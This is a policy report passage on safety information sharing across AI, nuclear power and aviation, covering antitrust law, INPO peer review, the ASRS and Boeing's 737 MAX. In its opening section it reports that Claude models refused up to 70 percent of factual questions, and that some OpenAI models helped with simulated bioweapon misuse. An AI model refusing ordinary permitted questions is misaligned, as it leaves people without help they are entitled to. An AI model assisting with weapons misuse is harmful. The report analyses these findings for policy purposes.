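In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models. Anthropic examined GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI examined Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company used tests it had developed for its own models, and each relaxed some of the external safeguards that would have interfered with the other's work. They published their results on 27 August 2025.

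Each company found weaknesses in the other's models. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, including requests about biological weapons. It judged o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, to be at least as well behaved overall as the Claude models. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following the developer's instructions when users gave conflicting ones, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions. The OpenAI reasoning models refused less often but made more mistakes.

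The exercise showed that rivals can test each other's models and publish unfavorable results without revealing how they train their own. Competitors also have skills that few auditors have, and they may think of tests that the developer's own staff missed.

The exercise was close to an AAL-1 audit, though. The testers could question the models but not inspect the companies' incident records, staff decisions or unreleased systems. The two sets of tests differed, so the results cannot be used to rank the companies. Tests built around one company's models may also work less well on another's. The findings were soon out of date, because both companies had released newer models by the time they published.

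A rival company also has conflicts of interest as an auditor. It gains customers when the other company looks unsafe, but it may hold back criticism if it expects the other company to test its models next. Publishing both reports on the same day reduced these temptations because readers could compare the reports and each company could answer the other's claims. A permanent arrangement would work better if an outside body chose the tests and ran them on every company's models.

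### What competition law allows

Rivals that exchange safety information must also comply with competition (antitrust) law. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so companies can break the law by agreeing to sell less or delay products, even if they believe they are acting for the public good.

The closest precedent is a 2014 statement on cybersecurity by the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the agencies considered sharing technical threat information unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if the companies designed the exchange properly. They distinguished such information from prices, output, customers, costs and strategic plans. Mondaq thinks discussions of model vulnerabilities, incidents and defences resemble the permitted exchanges, while discussions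 of capabilities, release dates and the pace of development come closer to restraining trade.

The table applies this distinction to the biology test. The cases are invented, and a court would look at the details of each.

| What one developer does | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Sends a rival the requests that produced the 3 dangerous answers | Similar to the technical information covered in 2014 |
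| Describes a filter that blocks them | A defensive measure, also similar |
| Reveals how capable its next model is and when it will be released | Closer to a strategic plan, and riskier |
| Agrees with the rival that both will delay their models until they fix the fault | An agreement on release timing, which might restrain trade |

The rival is free to delay its own model after hearing about the requests. The legal risk rises when the two companies decide on the delay together. The Forum's third category, capabilities of concern, therefore needs more care than the other two. A warning that a model can help design a pathogen need not include the model's release date or its scores on commercial tasks. The Forum says its procedures ensure compliance with antitrust law, but it has not published them in enough detail for outsiders to judge.

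In a September 2026 essay, Amodei called for the industry to slow down and asked the US government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Six days later, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, citing statements of support that the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made on the day of the essay, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

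Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs object to companies using an agreement to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They do not object to a company slowing down on its own. They will have to show that public expressions of support amounted to an agreement. Even if they succeed, the case as described would not make it illegal to warn a competitor about a jailbreak.

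Antitrust officials have mostly doubted that companies need an antitrust exemption. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any developer with a specific concern, Mondaq reports. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, was more suspicious, saying that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption want "barriers to entry", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and saw no need for a waiver.

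Lehane and Amodei may have been thinking of different conversations. Companies probably need no antitrust exemption to share internal audit results, but they might need one to agree on a slower pace. Combining the two requests is a mistake, because suspicion of a coordinated slowdown could then discourage the much safer exchange of technical findings. Some senators had sought to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still inviting contributors to debate whether rivals that coordinate the release of new capabilities need special protection.

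Companies can already ask the Justice Department for a business-review letter, in which the department says whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. According to Mondaq, the department was also considering new guidance. A letter or new guidance would reassure cautious lawyers but would not bind private plaintiffs, though courts may find the government's view persuasive. The accord does not remove the risk. Its signatories promise to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

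The largest developers could also turn the findings they share at these meetings into a standard that only they could afford to meet, which would protect them from smaller competitors. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a small group of commercially aligned companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Mondaq advises companies to consider whether an arrangement excludes others. When a jailbreak works on many models, a simple precaution is to send the warning and the fix to every developer that could be affected, including those outside the group.

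## Nuclear power: confidential peer reviews and the delayed news of Chernobyl

American nuclear utilities share more with one another than AI developers have agreed to share through the Frontier Model Forum. They inspect and grade one another's plants, and their chief executives hear every grade in a private meeting. The public sees neither the reports nor the grades. Governments report serious accidents to one another separately, under a treaty they adopted after the Soviet Union said nothing about Chernobyl for almost three days.

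### Why utilities founded INPO

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. That October, a presidential commission recommended that the industry set and police its own standards of excellence, as well as obey stricter federal rules. Utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011), which studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies.

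INPO is a non-profit company with no legal powers. Every company licensed to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States is a member. INPO describes its work in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), published by the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). INPO had 22 members, about 375 staff and a budget of about $110 million. Members pay dues based on how many sites and reactors they own, and their chief executives fill most of the seats on the board, so the companies INPO inspects control its budget. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has asked whether INPO can therefore be impartial.

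Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) gives the best-known explanation of why utilities accepted inspection by their peers. Officials he interviewed said that before the Three Mile Island accident, each utility behaved like an "island unto itself". Afterwards, utilities saw that one careless operator could ruin the business for everyone, because voters and politicians would not distinguish good operators from bad ones.

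This gives utilities a good reason to report faults to one another but not to the public, since they all fear bad publicity about any one plant.

### A plant evaluation

INPO visits each plant about every two years. Around 2010, a visiting team had about 20 members. A third were permanent inspectors, and another third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months. The rest came from other companies' plants for that visit only, and took what they learned back to their own plants.

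The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and another week or two writing up the findings and reviewing them with INPO's president. On site, it watched operators handle simulated emergencies and examined maintenance, engineering and training. It also assessed the plant's "safety culture", meaning whether leaders and staff treated safety as the overriding priority. INPO avoids writing its reports as checklists because it does not want plants to aim only at completing the listed items.

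Since 2021, INPO has alternated full reviews by 18 to 25 specialists with visits by a basic team of four, which it enlarges for weaker plants. Between visits, its staff follow each plant's operating data and send managers a summary twice a quarter. The change saves effort but makes INPO rely more on data from the plants.

At the end of each visit, the team meets the company's chief executive to present its findings and a grade from 1 (best) to 5. The team often adds impressions, some intuitive, about problems that have not yet affected the plant's performance. These may be the most valuable comments, but inspectors could hardly make them in a public document, and a regulator could not base a fine on them. INPO cannot grant the legal protection that some aviation programmes give people who report their own mistakes, so it relies mainly on confidentiality to encourage staff to talk.

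| Recipient | What it learns about one plant |
|---|---|
| The plant's managers and their chief executive | The full report, the grade and the team's impressions |
| Chief executives of other utilities | The grade |
| Staff at other plants | Useful lessons, without the plant's name |
| The industry's insurer | The grade and, by INPO's account, a copy of the report |
| The NRC | Whatever its inspectors read at the plant |
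| The public | Nothing |

Accounts differ on what the insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, receives. The oil spill commission reported that the insurer could view the grades at INPO's office but could not have copies. INPO says its members have told it to give the insurer the evaluation reports.

### Pressure from peers and insurers

INPO's president reads out every site's grade at an annual conference, with only the utilities' chief executives in the room. Around 2010, about 40 percent of the 66 sites had a 1, the top grade, and another 40 to 50 percent had a 2. The remaining 10 to 15 percent, or roughly 7 to 10 sites, had a 3 or a 4. A chief executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. A 5 would have led to a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At dinner, in front of everyone at the conference, INPO congratulated only the plants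 with a 1.

An executive will find it harder to mislead 25 other people who run reactors than to explain away a critical newspaper article. These peers also have a reason to help, and may lend staff to a struggling plant.

The insurer, which covers owners for plant damage, decontamination and interruptions to their power supply, charges less for sites with good grades. It also requires owners to belong to INPO or show that they have equivalent oversight. No owner had left INPO by 2011. INPO can suspend a member that ignores its findings, after appealing to the chief executive and then the company's board. The insurer's membership rule means that even an unpublished finding can have financial consequences. Without that rule, suspension would mean little more than losing INPO's services.

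INPO needed the government's help even in the best-known case of its influence. In December 1984, its inspectors began reporting serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. INPO arranged more inspections, held meetings and sent letters. The NRC shut the plant down in March 1987, partly because of INPO's concerns. When the owner, Philadelphia Electric, proposed a recovery plan, a panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

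The case gave INPO a reputation for toughness. But peer pressure worked slowly because the executive at fault would not listen. The shutdown came more than two years after the first warnings, and people living near Peach Bottom could not read INPO's findings during that time.

The oil spill commission credits INPO with helping the industry improve, citing fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and a sixfold reduction in the radiation accident rate since the 1980s. The NRC was also changing its inspections in those decades, so these figures cannot isolate the effect of peer review. INPO admits that the industry is struggling to meet its current target of halving the number of "consequential events" from the 2021 level.

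### What the regulator may read

Until August 1990, the NRC inspectors stationed at each plant decided for themselves whether to read INPO's reports. The agency changed this policy after members of Congress complained that it had not reviewed some INPO reports on the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire before licensing the plant to run at full power. According to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), an audit for Congress, inspectors now had to read every evaluation and record that they had done so. They also had to check whether each evaluation broadly agreed with the NRC's own results and whether the utility had reported any significant safety problems.

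The inspectors could not take the reports away, copy them for colleagues or use them as a basis for regulatory action. The public can request only records that an agency holds, so a report that an inspector had only read could not be released through a records request. NRC staff told GAO that they would have to release an INPO report in the agency's possession if the law required it. The NRC had been less careful in INPO's early years. The NRC (2020) has posted documents from a response to a records request, including evaluations of the Browns Ferry plant from 1982 and the Hatch plant from 1983.

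A regulator can end up inspecting less when INPO already inspects the same plants. In 1991 GAO found no evidence that the NRC was substituting INPO's evaluations for its own, but the NRC had done so to some extent before. In 1981 it sent special teams to ten plants to examine how managers controlled safety, then cut these visits to between three and six a year because INPO was making similar ones. NRC staff considered INPO's visits more comprehensive, so safety may not have suffered, but the public lost access to some information.

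GAO found a similar loss in the NRC's public warnings. The agency issued about 90 information notices a year to alert utilities to problems that might affect several plants. About 12 times in two years, or once for every 15 notices it published, it decided against issuing one because INPO had already told the industry. In February 1990, for example, NRC staff were drafting a warning about badly adjusted relief valves when INPO sent out its own. INPO's warning reached the utilities, but the public did not learn that the NRC considered the problem widespread.

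GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices regardless of what INPO had sent. This was sensible, because a duplicate notice is little burden. The missing notices did limited harm, though, since utilities also had to report many individual events directly to the NRC, which made those reports public.

Confidentiality does not cover violations of the law. INPO first tells the utility what it should report to the NRC. If the utility has broken federal rules and does not report it, INPO promises to make sure the NRC finds out.

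### *Critical Mass* and the secrecy of voluntary reports

INPO also analyses accidents and faults and sends its members reports on the lessons for other plants. These reports rely partly on candid comments from plant employees. INPO gave the reports to the NRC on condition that the agency kept them secret. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. The NRC refused, citing an exemption for confidential commercial information.

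Under a 1974 precedent, information counted as confidential if its release would probably either make it harder for the government to get necessary information in future or substantially harm the supplier's competitive position. The NRC had trouble meeting the first condition because it could order utilities to hand over the reports.

In 1992, after eight years of conflicting decisions, the full federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the NRC by seven votes to four in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The court limited the 1974 test to information that suppliers must provide. The government can keep voluntarily provided commercial information secret if the supplier would not customarily release it to the public. The Supreme Court declined to review the case on 22 March 1993, the Department of Justice reported.

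The majority reasoned that companies would stop volunteering information if the government broke its promises. An earlier panel had asked for testimony from ordinary plant employees on whether secrecy affected their willingness to talk to INPO. The full court set that decision aside and called the danger "a matter of common sense". The court may be right, but its ruling is weak evidence that employees would have stopped talking.

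The campaigners warned that agencies and companies could agree on voluntary reporting to keep information from the public. They alleged that the NRC had planned much broader mandatory reporting until INPO offered to run a voluntary system. The D.C. Circuit replied that the law does not require an agency to use its powers in the way that makes the most information public. In dissent, Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who joined the Supreme Court the next year, objected that suppliers could make information confidential by withholding it long enough to establish a custom, and that no judge would ask whether the custom was reasonable.

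In June 2019 the Supreme Court changed the test for whether information that suppliers must give the government is confidential. *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, a case about shops' sales under the food stamp programme, removed the need to show substantial competitive harm. Commercial information is now confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private too. The Court left open whether that promise is always necessary.

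The 2019 ruling weakens one argument for voluntary reporting. In 1992, a regulator that forced companies to hand over safety reports risked having to publish them. Today it can demand the reports and promise to keep their commercial contents private, so confidentiality depends less on letting companies choose what to send.

### Davis-Besse and TEPCO

Two cases that became public in 2002 show that a shared reputation does not always lead operators to police one another. That March, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Leaking boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction, had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about a centimetre thick was holding back the high-pressure cooling water.

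The NRC had wanted plants at high risk of cracks in this area to inspect for them by the end of 2001, but the owner, FirstEnergy, persuaded it to wait until February 2002. The company later admitted that employees had given the NRC false information about the reactor's condition and past inspections, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million.

Delay had already caused trouble at the same plant. GAO recounts that the NRC found a possible weakness in the plant's feedwater system in 1979 and recommended an extra pump, but gave the owner time to study alternatives. In 1985, before the owner had installed the pump, a series of equipment failures and operator errors disabled the system.

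Every utility would have suffered from an accident at Davis-Besse, but only FirstEnergy saved money by running the reactor for a few more weeks. Rees explains why the other utilities would have wanted to stop FirstEnergy, but they could do so only if they knew about the corrosion.

INPO responded in 2003 by starting special review visits after what the NRC report calls "several notable events" involving leaks and corrosion in reactors of this type. It published *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* in 2004. But because its evaluations are confidential, outsiders cannot easily check whether its regular teams had noticed the signs of corrosion at Davis-Besse or how they had graded the plant.

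In August 2002 the Japanese government announced that Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), the country's largest utility, had falsified inspection records in the 1980s and 1990s, in some cases to hide cracks in reactor parts. A former inspector for General Electric, a TEPCO contractor, had told the government about falsified records two years earlier. TEPCO's chairman and president resigned, and by April 2003 the company had temporarily shut all 17 of its reactors.

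The shutdowns support the first half of Rees's argument, since TEPCO lost the use of all its reactors over false records at some of them. They give less reason to hope that peers will find the problem first. Visiting experts depend partly on the records an operator shows them, and in this case a contractor's employee knew the records were false. A peer review system therefore needs a way for such people to reach someone outside the company, and a regulator that acts quickly when they do.

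A shared reputation may not even lead an industry to set up peer reviews. Oil companies also suffer when one of them has a disaster, but before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill they relied heavily for safety standards on the American Petroleum Institute, which was also their main lobbyist. One industry representative told the oil spill commission that the institute's standards had come to express the "lowest common denominator". INPO stays out of lobbying and publicity for nuclear power to protect its credibility.

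The commission also identified reasons that peer review suits nuclear power better than oil. Reactors sit at a limited number of fixed sites and use a few well-known designs, so a visiting inspector sees little that a competitor could use. An oil company has more to protect, because its drilling technology may give it an advantage. Oil executives also wanted assurance that joint safety work would not lead to antitrust claims. The commission still recommended a safety institute for the oil industry, separate from the industry's lobbyists and in addition to government oversight.

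### Chernobyl and the duty to notify

Chernobyl exposed a problem that INPO could not help with, a government keeping an accident from its neighbours. Explosions destroyed a reactor at the plant, in Soviet Ukraine, at 1.23 a.m. on 26 April 1986. On the morning of 28 April, a worker set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark plant in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres away. Swedish officials first suspected a leak at Forsmark. Readings elsewhere and the wind direction then pointed to the Soviet Union, but officials in Moscow at first denied knowing of an accident. That evening, almost 68 hours after the explosions, the Soviet authorities confirmed the accident in a few sentences.

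During those hours, other governments could not decide whether to warn people about contaminated milk or tell them to stay indoors. Sweden learned of the danger only because its instruments detected radioactive material that had crossed its border.

Governments responded within five months by adopting the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September 1986. It came into force on 27 October. The duty to notify applies when an accident releases or is likely to release radioactive material, and the release has crossed or may cross a border and could affect another country's radiological safety. The country where the accident happened must "forthwith" tell the countries that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, and give the accident's nature, time and, where appropriate, exact location. It must also promptly supply available information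 that would help them limit the harm.

The convention sets no deadline in hours and no radiation level that triggers the duty to notify. The country with the accident first judges whether other countries could be affected, and it faces no fine for notifying them late. Notification of accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary. The duty also falls on governments, so a utility that deceives its own regulator can leave its government with nothing to report.

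The largest gap is in warnings before an accident. Neither the hole at Davis-Besse nor TEPCO's false records released radiation across a border, so the convention didn't require notification of either, though other countries with similar reactors had good reason to want it. Countries depend even more on disclosure to learn of a hole in a reactor lid, because it won't set off radiation alarms abroad as the cloud from Chernobyl did in Sweden.

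A later treaty, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, covers some of this. Article 19 requires member states to ensure that operators promptly report significant incidents to their regulator, and that operators and regulators share important lessons internationally. Member states also write reports on their own nuclear safety and review one another's. The United States published its report for the April 2026 review meeting. It explains how the American system works in general, but not how INPO graded any particular plant.

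### The World Association of Nuclear Operators

After Chernobyl, operators also created their own international body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), in 1989. In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, an American Nuclear Society interview with INPO, Place describes WANO's purpose as sharing best practices and lessons learned. Through WANO, a plant in one country can warn plants in another about a fault without waiting for their governments to talk.

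INPO runs one of WANO's four regional centres, in Atlanta. Its members include every American nuclear utility and companies from Canada, China, Mexico, Romania, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. It collects their data and event reports for WANO, and passes on reports from the rest of the world. INPO and WANO have also agreed on common standards for judging plants, so teams in different regions should look for the same things.

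Governments can still restrict what operators share. INPO's policy is to give WANO all its event reports and guidelines, but INPO says that American export controls have reduced this sharing in recent years. A utility abroad could therefore miss a warning that INPO and its members wanted to send.

The 2011 disaster at TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant also exposed weaknesses in WANO's reviews, which had focused more on preventing accidents than on coping with them. In October 2011, WANO's members agreed to add emergency preparation and the management of severe accidents to the reviews, and to hold them more often. But WANO keeps its reviews confidential, so the public cannot easily find out whether its teams had warned TEPCO before the disaster. WANO could make this easier to check, without revealing what its teams found, by publishing the date of each review and the number of problems the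 operator has not yet fixed.

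## Aviation: protected reporting and the test results Boeing did not share

American pilots can admit a mistake to a national reporting system and usually avoid punishment. The system has collected more than two million reports and led to many small repairs. It did not reveal what Boeing learned in 2012, when one of its test pilots reacted slowly to a simulated fault in the flight controls of the 737 MAX airliner. Two of the aircraft later crashed after the same kind of fault, killing 346 people.

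### Why pilots report to NASA

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew had a close call similar to the fatal TWA crash that followed in December. The pilots told their company, but according to NASA (2021), there was no way to warn other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, began collecting such reports itself in 1975. On an early form, the FAA promised not to take disciplinary action over an incident if someone reported it within five days.

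The FAA also fines pilots and suspends their licences. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that this role would discourage people from trusting the programme, so it asked NASA to receive the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) started in April 1976. The FAA helps pay for it and grants the immunity, but it may not ask NASA who filed a report. California's SB 53 offers less protection, because the agency that receives incident reports may pass them to the attorney general.

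### One report's route through the system

Suppose a pilot taxiing in the rain at Los Angeles International Airport turns onto closed pavement because she cannot make out the painted X that marks it. Nobody is hurt, but she has broken a rule. She reports this to NASA on a form with her name and contact details on a strip at the top.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts from a staff of experienced pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics screen the report within five working days. One may phone her with questions. If the hazard needs attention, they send a notice without her name to whoever can fix it. NASA date-stamps the strip, returns it to her and deletes anything else that could identify her. If the analysts select the report for full analysis, a coded version goes into a public database. NASA then destroys the original.

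This example uses an invented pilot but a real X marking. In 2023, an airport representative responded to an ASRS notice about the airport's markings. The representative said that the area met standards but that the X might be hard to see in bad weather, so the airport would repaint it larger and closer to the runway's edge.

The returned strip protects the pilot if the FAA learns of her mistake from someone else, such as the control tower. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency may still find that she committed a violation, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she can prove that she reported within ten days. The violation must also have been inadvertent, and it must not have involved a crime or accident or shown that she lacked the competence to fly. She must have had no other violation in the previous five years.

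These conditions make it hard for a reckless pilot to use the system to avoid penalties. NASA sends reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with names attached, so the protection mainly covers events that could have ended badly but did not. Most of SB 53's incident classes, by contrast, require a report only after someone has been harmed.

### Two million reports and their limits

The ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first. In 2023 it received 106,087, or about 8,800 a month, which brought the total to 2,068,784. By then NASA had sent 7,436 safety alerts, roughly one for every 278 reports. Of the 1,556 alerts from 2014 to 2023, 389 concerned airport facilities and 295 concerned aircraft systems.

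Some people report for reasons other than immunity. According to AOPA, about 42 percent of reports have nothing to do with infractions, so the people who file them have no penalty to avoid. They may expect someone to act on what they report, which takes money. An older InvestigateWest article found that the staff fully processed only 20 percent of reports because funding had not grown since 1997.

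The number of reports does not measure the system's effect on safety. It fell by 39 percent from 2019 to 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, so it partly reflects how much people fly. It also depends on how willing people are to file reports. The reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns against treating the reports as a statistically valid sample. A fall in accidents would not show the system's effect either, because aircraft, training and warning equipment improved over the same decades. The repairs are better evidence, since a reader can trace the Los Angeles case from a notice to a change on the ground. But nobody knows whether the old X would ever have caused a crash.

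### What competing airlines pool

Airlines also check flight data for problems that pilots may not have noticed. In programmes called Flight Operational Quality Assurance, an airline downloads recordings from its ordinary flights, and software picks out events such as an approach that was too fast. Employees can report their own mistakes through Aviation Safety Action Programs, in which a committee from the airline, the FAA and usually the employees' union reviews each report. An airline may also send copies of its internal reports to the ASRS.

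Federal rules bar the FAA from using recordings from an approved programme to punish the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Other rules let the agency withhold voluntarily submitted safety information from the public. The FAA sits on the committee that reads employee reports, so employees have to trust it to keep its promise of protection. Under the ASRS, by contrast, the FAA learns who filed a report only if the report concerns an accident or a crime.

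Since 2007, the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme has combined data from competing airlines. MITRE, a non-profit company, holds the data and removes identifying details from the results. An airline can compare its rate of, say, badly flown approaches with the combined rate, but cannot look up a competitor's rate.

Pooling helps most with rare events. If something goes wrong once in 100,000 flights, an airline with 50,000 flights a year will see it about once every two years and may take it for bad luck. Twenty such airlines together would see it about ten times a year. But the flight data begin only when airlines start flying an aircraft, and the MAX entered service in May 2017, more than four years after the simulator test.

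### What Boeing knew and what it told the FAA

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in certain conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading activated MCAS repeatedly, and the pilots could not regain control.

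The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after collecting an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others.

| Date | What Boeing knew or did | What the FAA learned |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot takes more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and finds the result "catastrophic" | Nothing, as far as the committee could establish |
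| June 2013 | Staff agree to describe MCAS as an addition to an older system | No evidence that it heard of the plan |
| March 2016 | Managers let MCAS move the tail further at low speed; hours later, Boeing asks to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | It approves the removal, but the officials responsible do not know about the redesign |
| June 2016 | After a test flight, an employee warns about the effect of faulty sensor data on MCAS | Nothing from that employee |
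| August 2017 | Boeing reports to its software supplier that a warning light does not work on most MAX aircraft | Nothing until after the first crash |
| 29 October 2018 | A Lion Air MAX crashes in Indonesia, killing 189 people | – |
| December 2018 | Boeing briefs the FAA on how it developed MCAS | Boeing had not repeated its failure analysis after the 2016 redesign |
| 10 March 2019 | An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashes, killing 157 people | It grounds the MAX three days later |

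Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond to this kind of fault within four seconds. One slow reaction in a simulator does not show how most pilots would behave, but it was a good reason to test more of them. The result appeared in at least six internal Boeing documents between 2015 and 2018. Yet Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the committee that he had not known about it when he approved the redesign. Similarly, OpenAI's leaders did not know in July 2026 about a message board that their own responders had found. A regulator who questioned only senior managers could get honest answers and still miss such findings.

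Boeing told the committee it had found no record of giving these documents to the FAA, and explained that no rule required it to. In February 2019, a draft FAA review concluded that Boeing had complied with the regulations on MCAS. The committee considered Boeing's failure to share the documents inexcusable and argued for a duty to disclose. Congress created such a duty in December 2020, requiring manufacturers to tell the FAA how systems that can act without the pilots' command might fail.

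Boeing was required to deliver the MAX with a working warning light that told pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, the light worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which left it disabled on more than 80 percent of MAX aircraft. Boeing decided to delay the fix until 2020, when it planned to launch another version of the MAX. It drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. In August 2018, a year after finding the fault, it gave Lion Air a manual that described the light as if it worked. A working light would not have stopped MCAS, but it could have alerted pilots and mechanics to the bad sensor.

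The FAA authorises some Boeing employees to check designs on its behalf. At least four of these representatives knew about the 10-second result, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The arrangement resembles an internal audit team that answers to the managers it checks. It was still causing problems in September 2025, when the FAA proposed to fine Boeing $3.1 million for several safety violations and for interfering with safety officials' independence, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026).

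More disclosure might not have been enough. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix to MCAS there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA said it lacked the data to justify grounding the MAX, and let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In December 2019 the FAA's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, still seemed unaware of the 10-second result, five weeks after a widely reported congressional hearing made it public.

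### Airbus and the price of simulator training

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. An industry analyst estimated in 2011 that a new aircraft would cost about $10 billion and new engines for the existing 737 about $3 billion. The cheaper plan also let Boeing promise airlines that pilots of the previous 737 could switch to the MAX without simulator training.

Boeing had a financial reason to keep that promise. Under a December 2011 contract, it had to cut Southwest Airlines' price for each MAX by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator sessions. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options for 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and $391 million.

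The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found several decisions that fit this incentive. Minutes from June 2013 record a warning that presenting MCAS as new could have "a greater certification and training impact". The same year, managers rejected an extra airspeed indicator, partly because it might have led to simulator training. In 2014 Boeing announced that pilots would not need a simulator course, two years before the FAA provisionally agreed. Its chief technical pilot for the 737 later talked at least one airline out of simulator training and boasted to a colleague about the money he had saved the company.

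The evidence of motive is strongest for the way Boeing described MCAS, because the company's own minutes record its reasons. Its motive for withholding the 2012 result can only be inferred, though reasonably, since a pilot needing more than 10 seconds to respond suggests a need for training. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the March 2016 redesign with its request to change the manual. Boeing seems to have delayed fixing the warning light for convenience rather than to avoid training. Pressure from Airbus explains why Boeing wanted a cheap and quick programme, but its clearest reason to play down MCAS was a promise to its own customers.

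### A criminal case without a conviction

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA group that evaluates pilot training. *Boeing Charged with 737 Max Fraud Conspiracy* (Department of Justice, 2021) announced a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors postpone prosecution while the company meets certain conditions. The law firm Constantine Cannon (2021) reports that Boeing admitted concealing changes to MCAS. The admission did not depend on the 2012 test, which Boeing had no duty to report.

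Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, of which $1.77 billion was compensation for airlines, $500 million went to a fund for the victims' families, and $243.6 million was the criminal penalty. The penalty was well within the range of what the Southwest clause alone might have cost. A company deciding whether to disclose would also have to consider the compensation and the long grounding of its aircraft, but Boeing incurred those losses only because the aircraft crashed.

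Two days before the agreement was due to expire on 7 January 2024, a panel blew off a MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight. In May 2024, prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), a post by the families' lawyer. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms. In May 2025, under a new administration, the Justice Department dropped its demand for a guilty plea. The new deal included another $243.6 million fine, $444.5 million for the families and $455 million for safety and compliance programmes.

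O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. He wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" but that he had no authority to refuse it. Prosecutors had argued that a jury might acquit Boeing (Yamat, *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court*), and Boeing's lawyer said that more than 60 families supported the deal. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal on 31 March 2026 (WTOP, *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2026) and refused to rehear the case in May (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). More than seven years after the first crash, Boeing had paid large sums but had not been convicted in the case.

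### Why protected reports did not reveal the flaw

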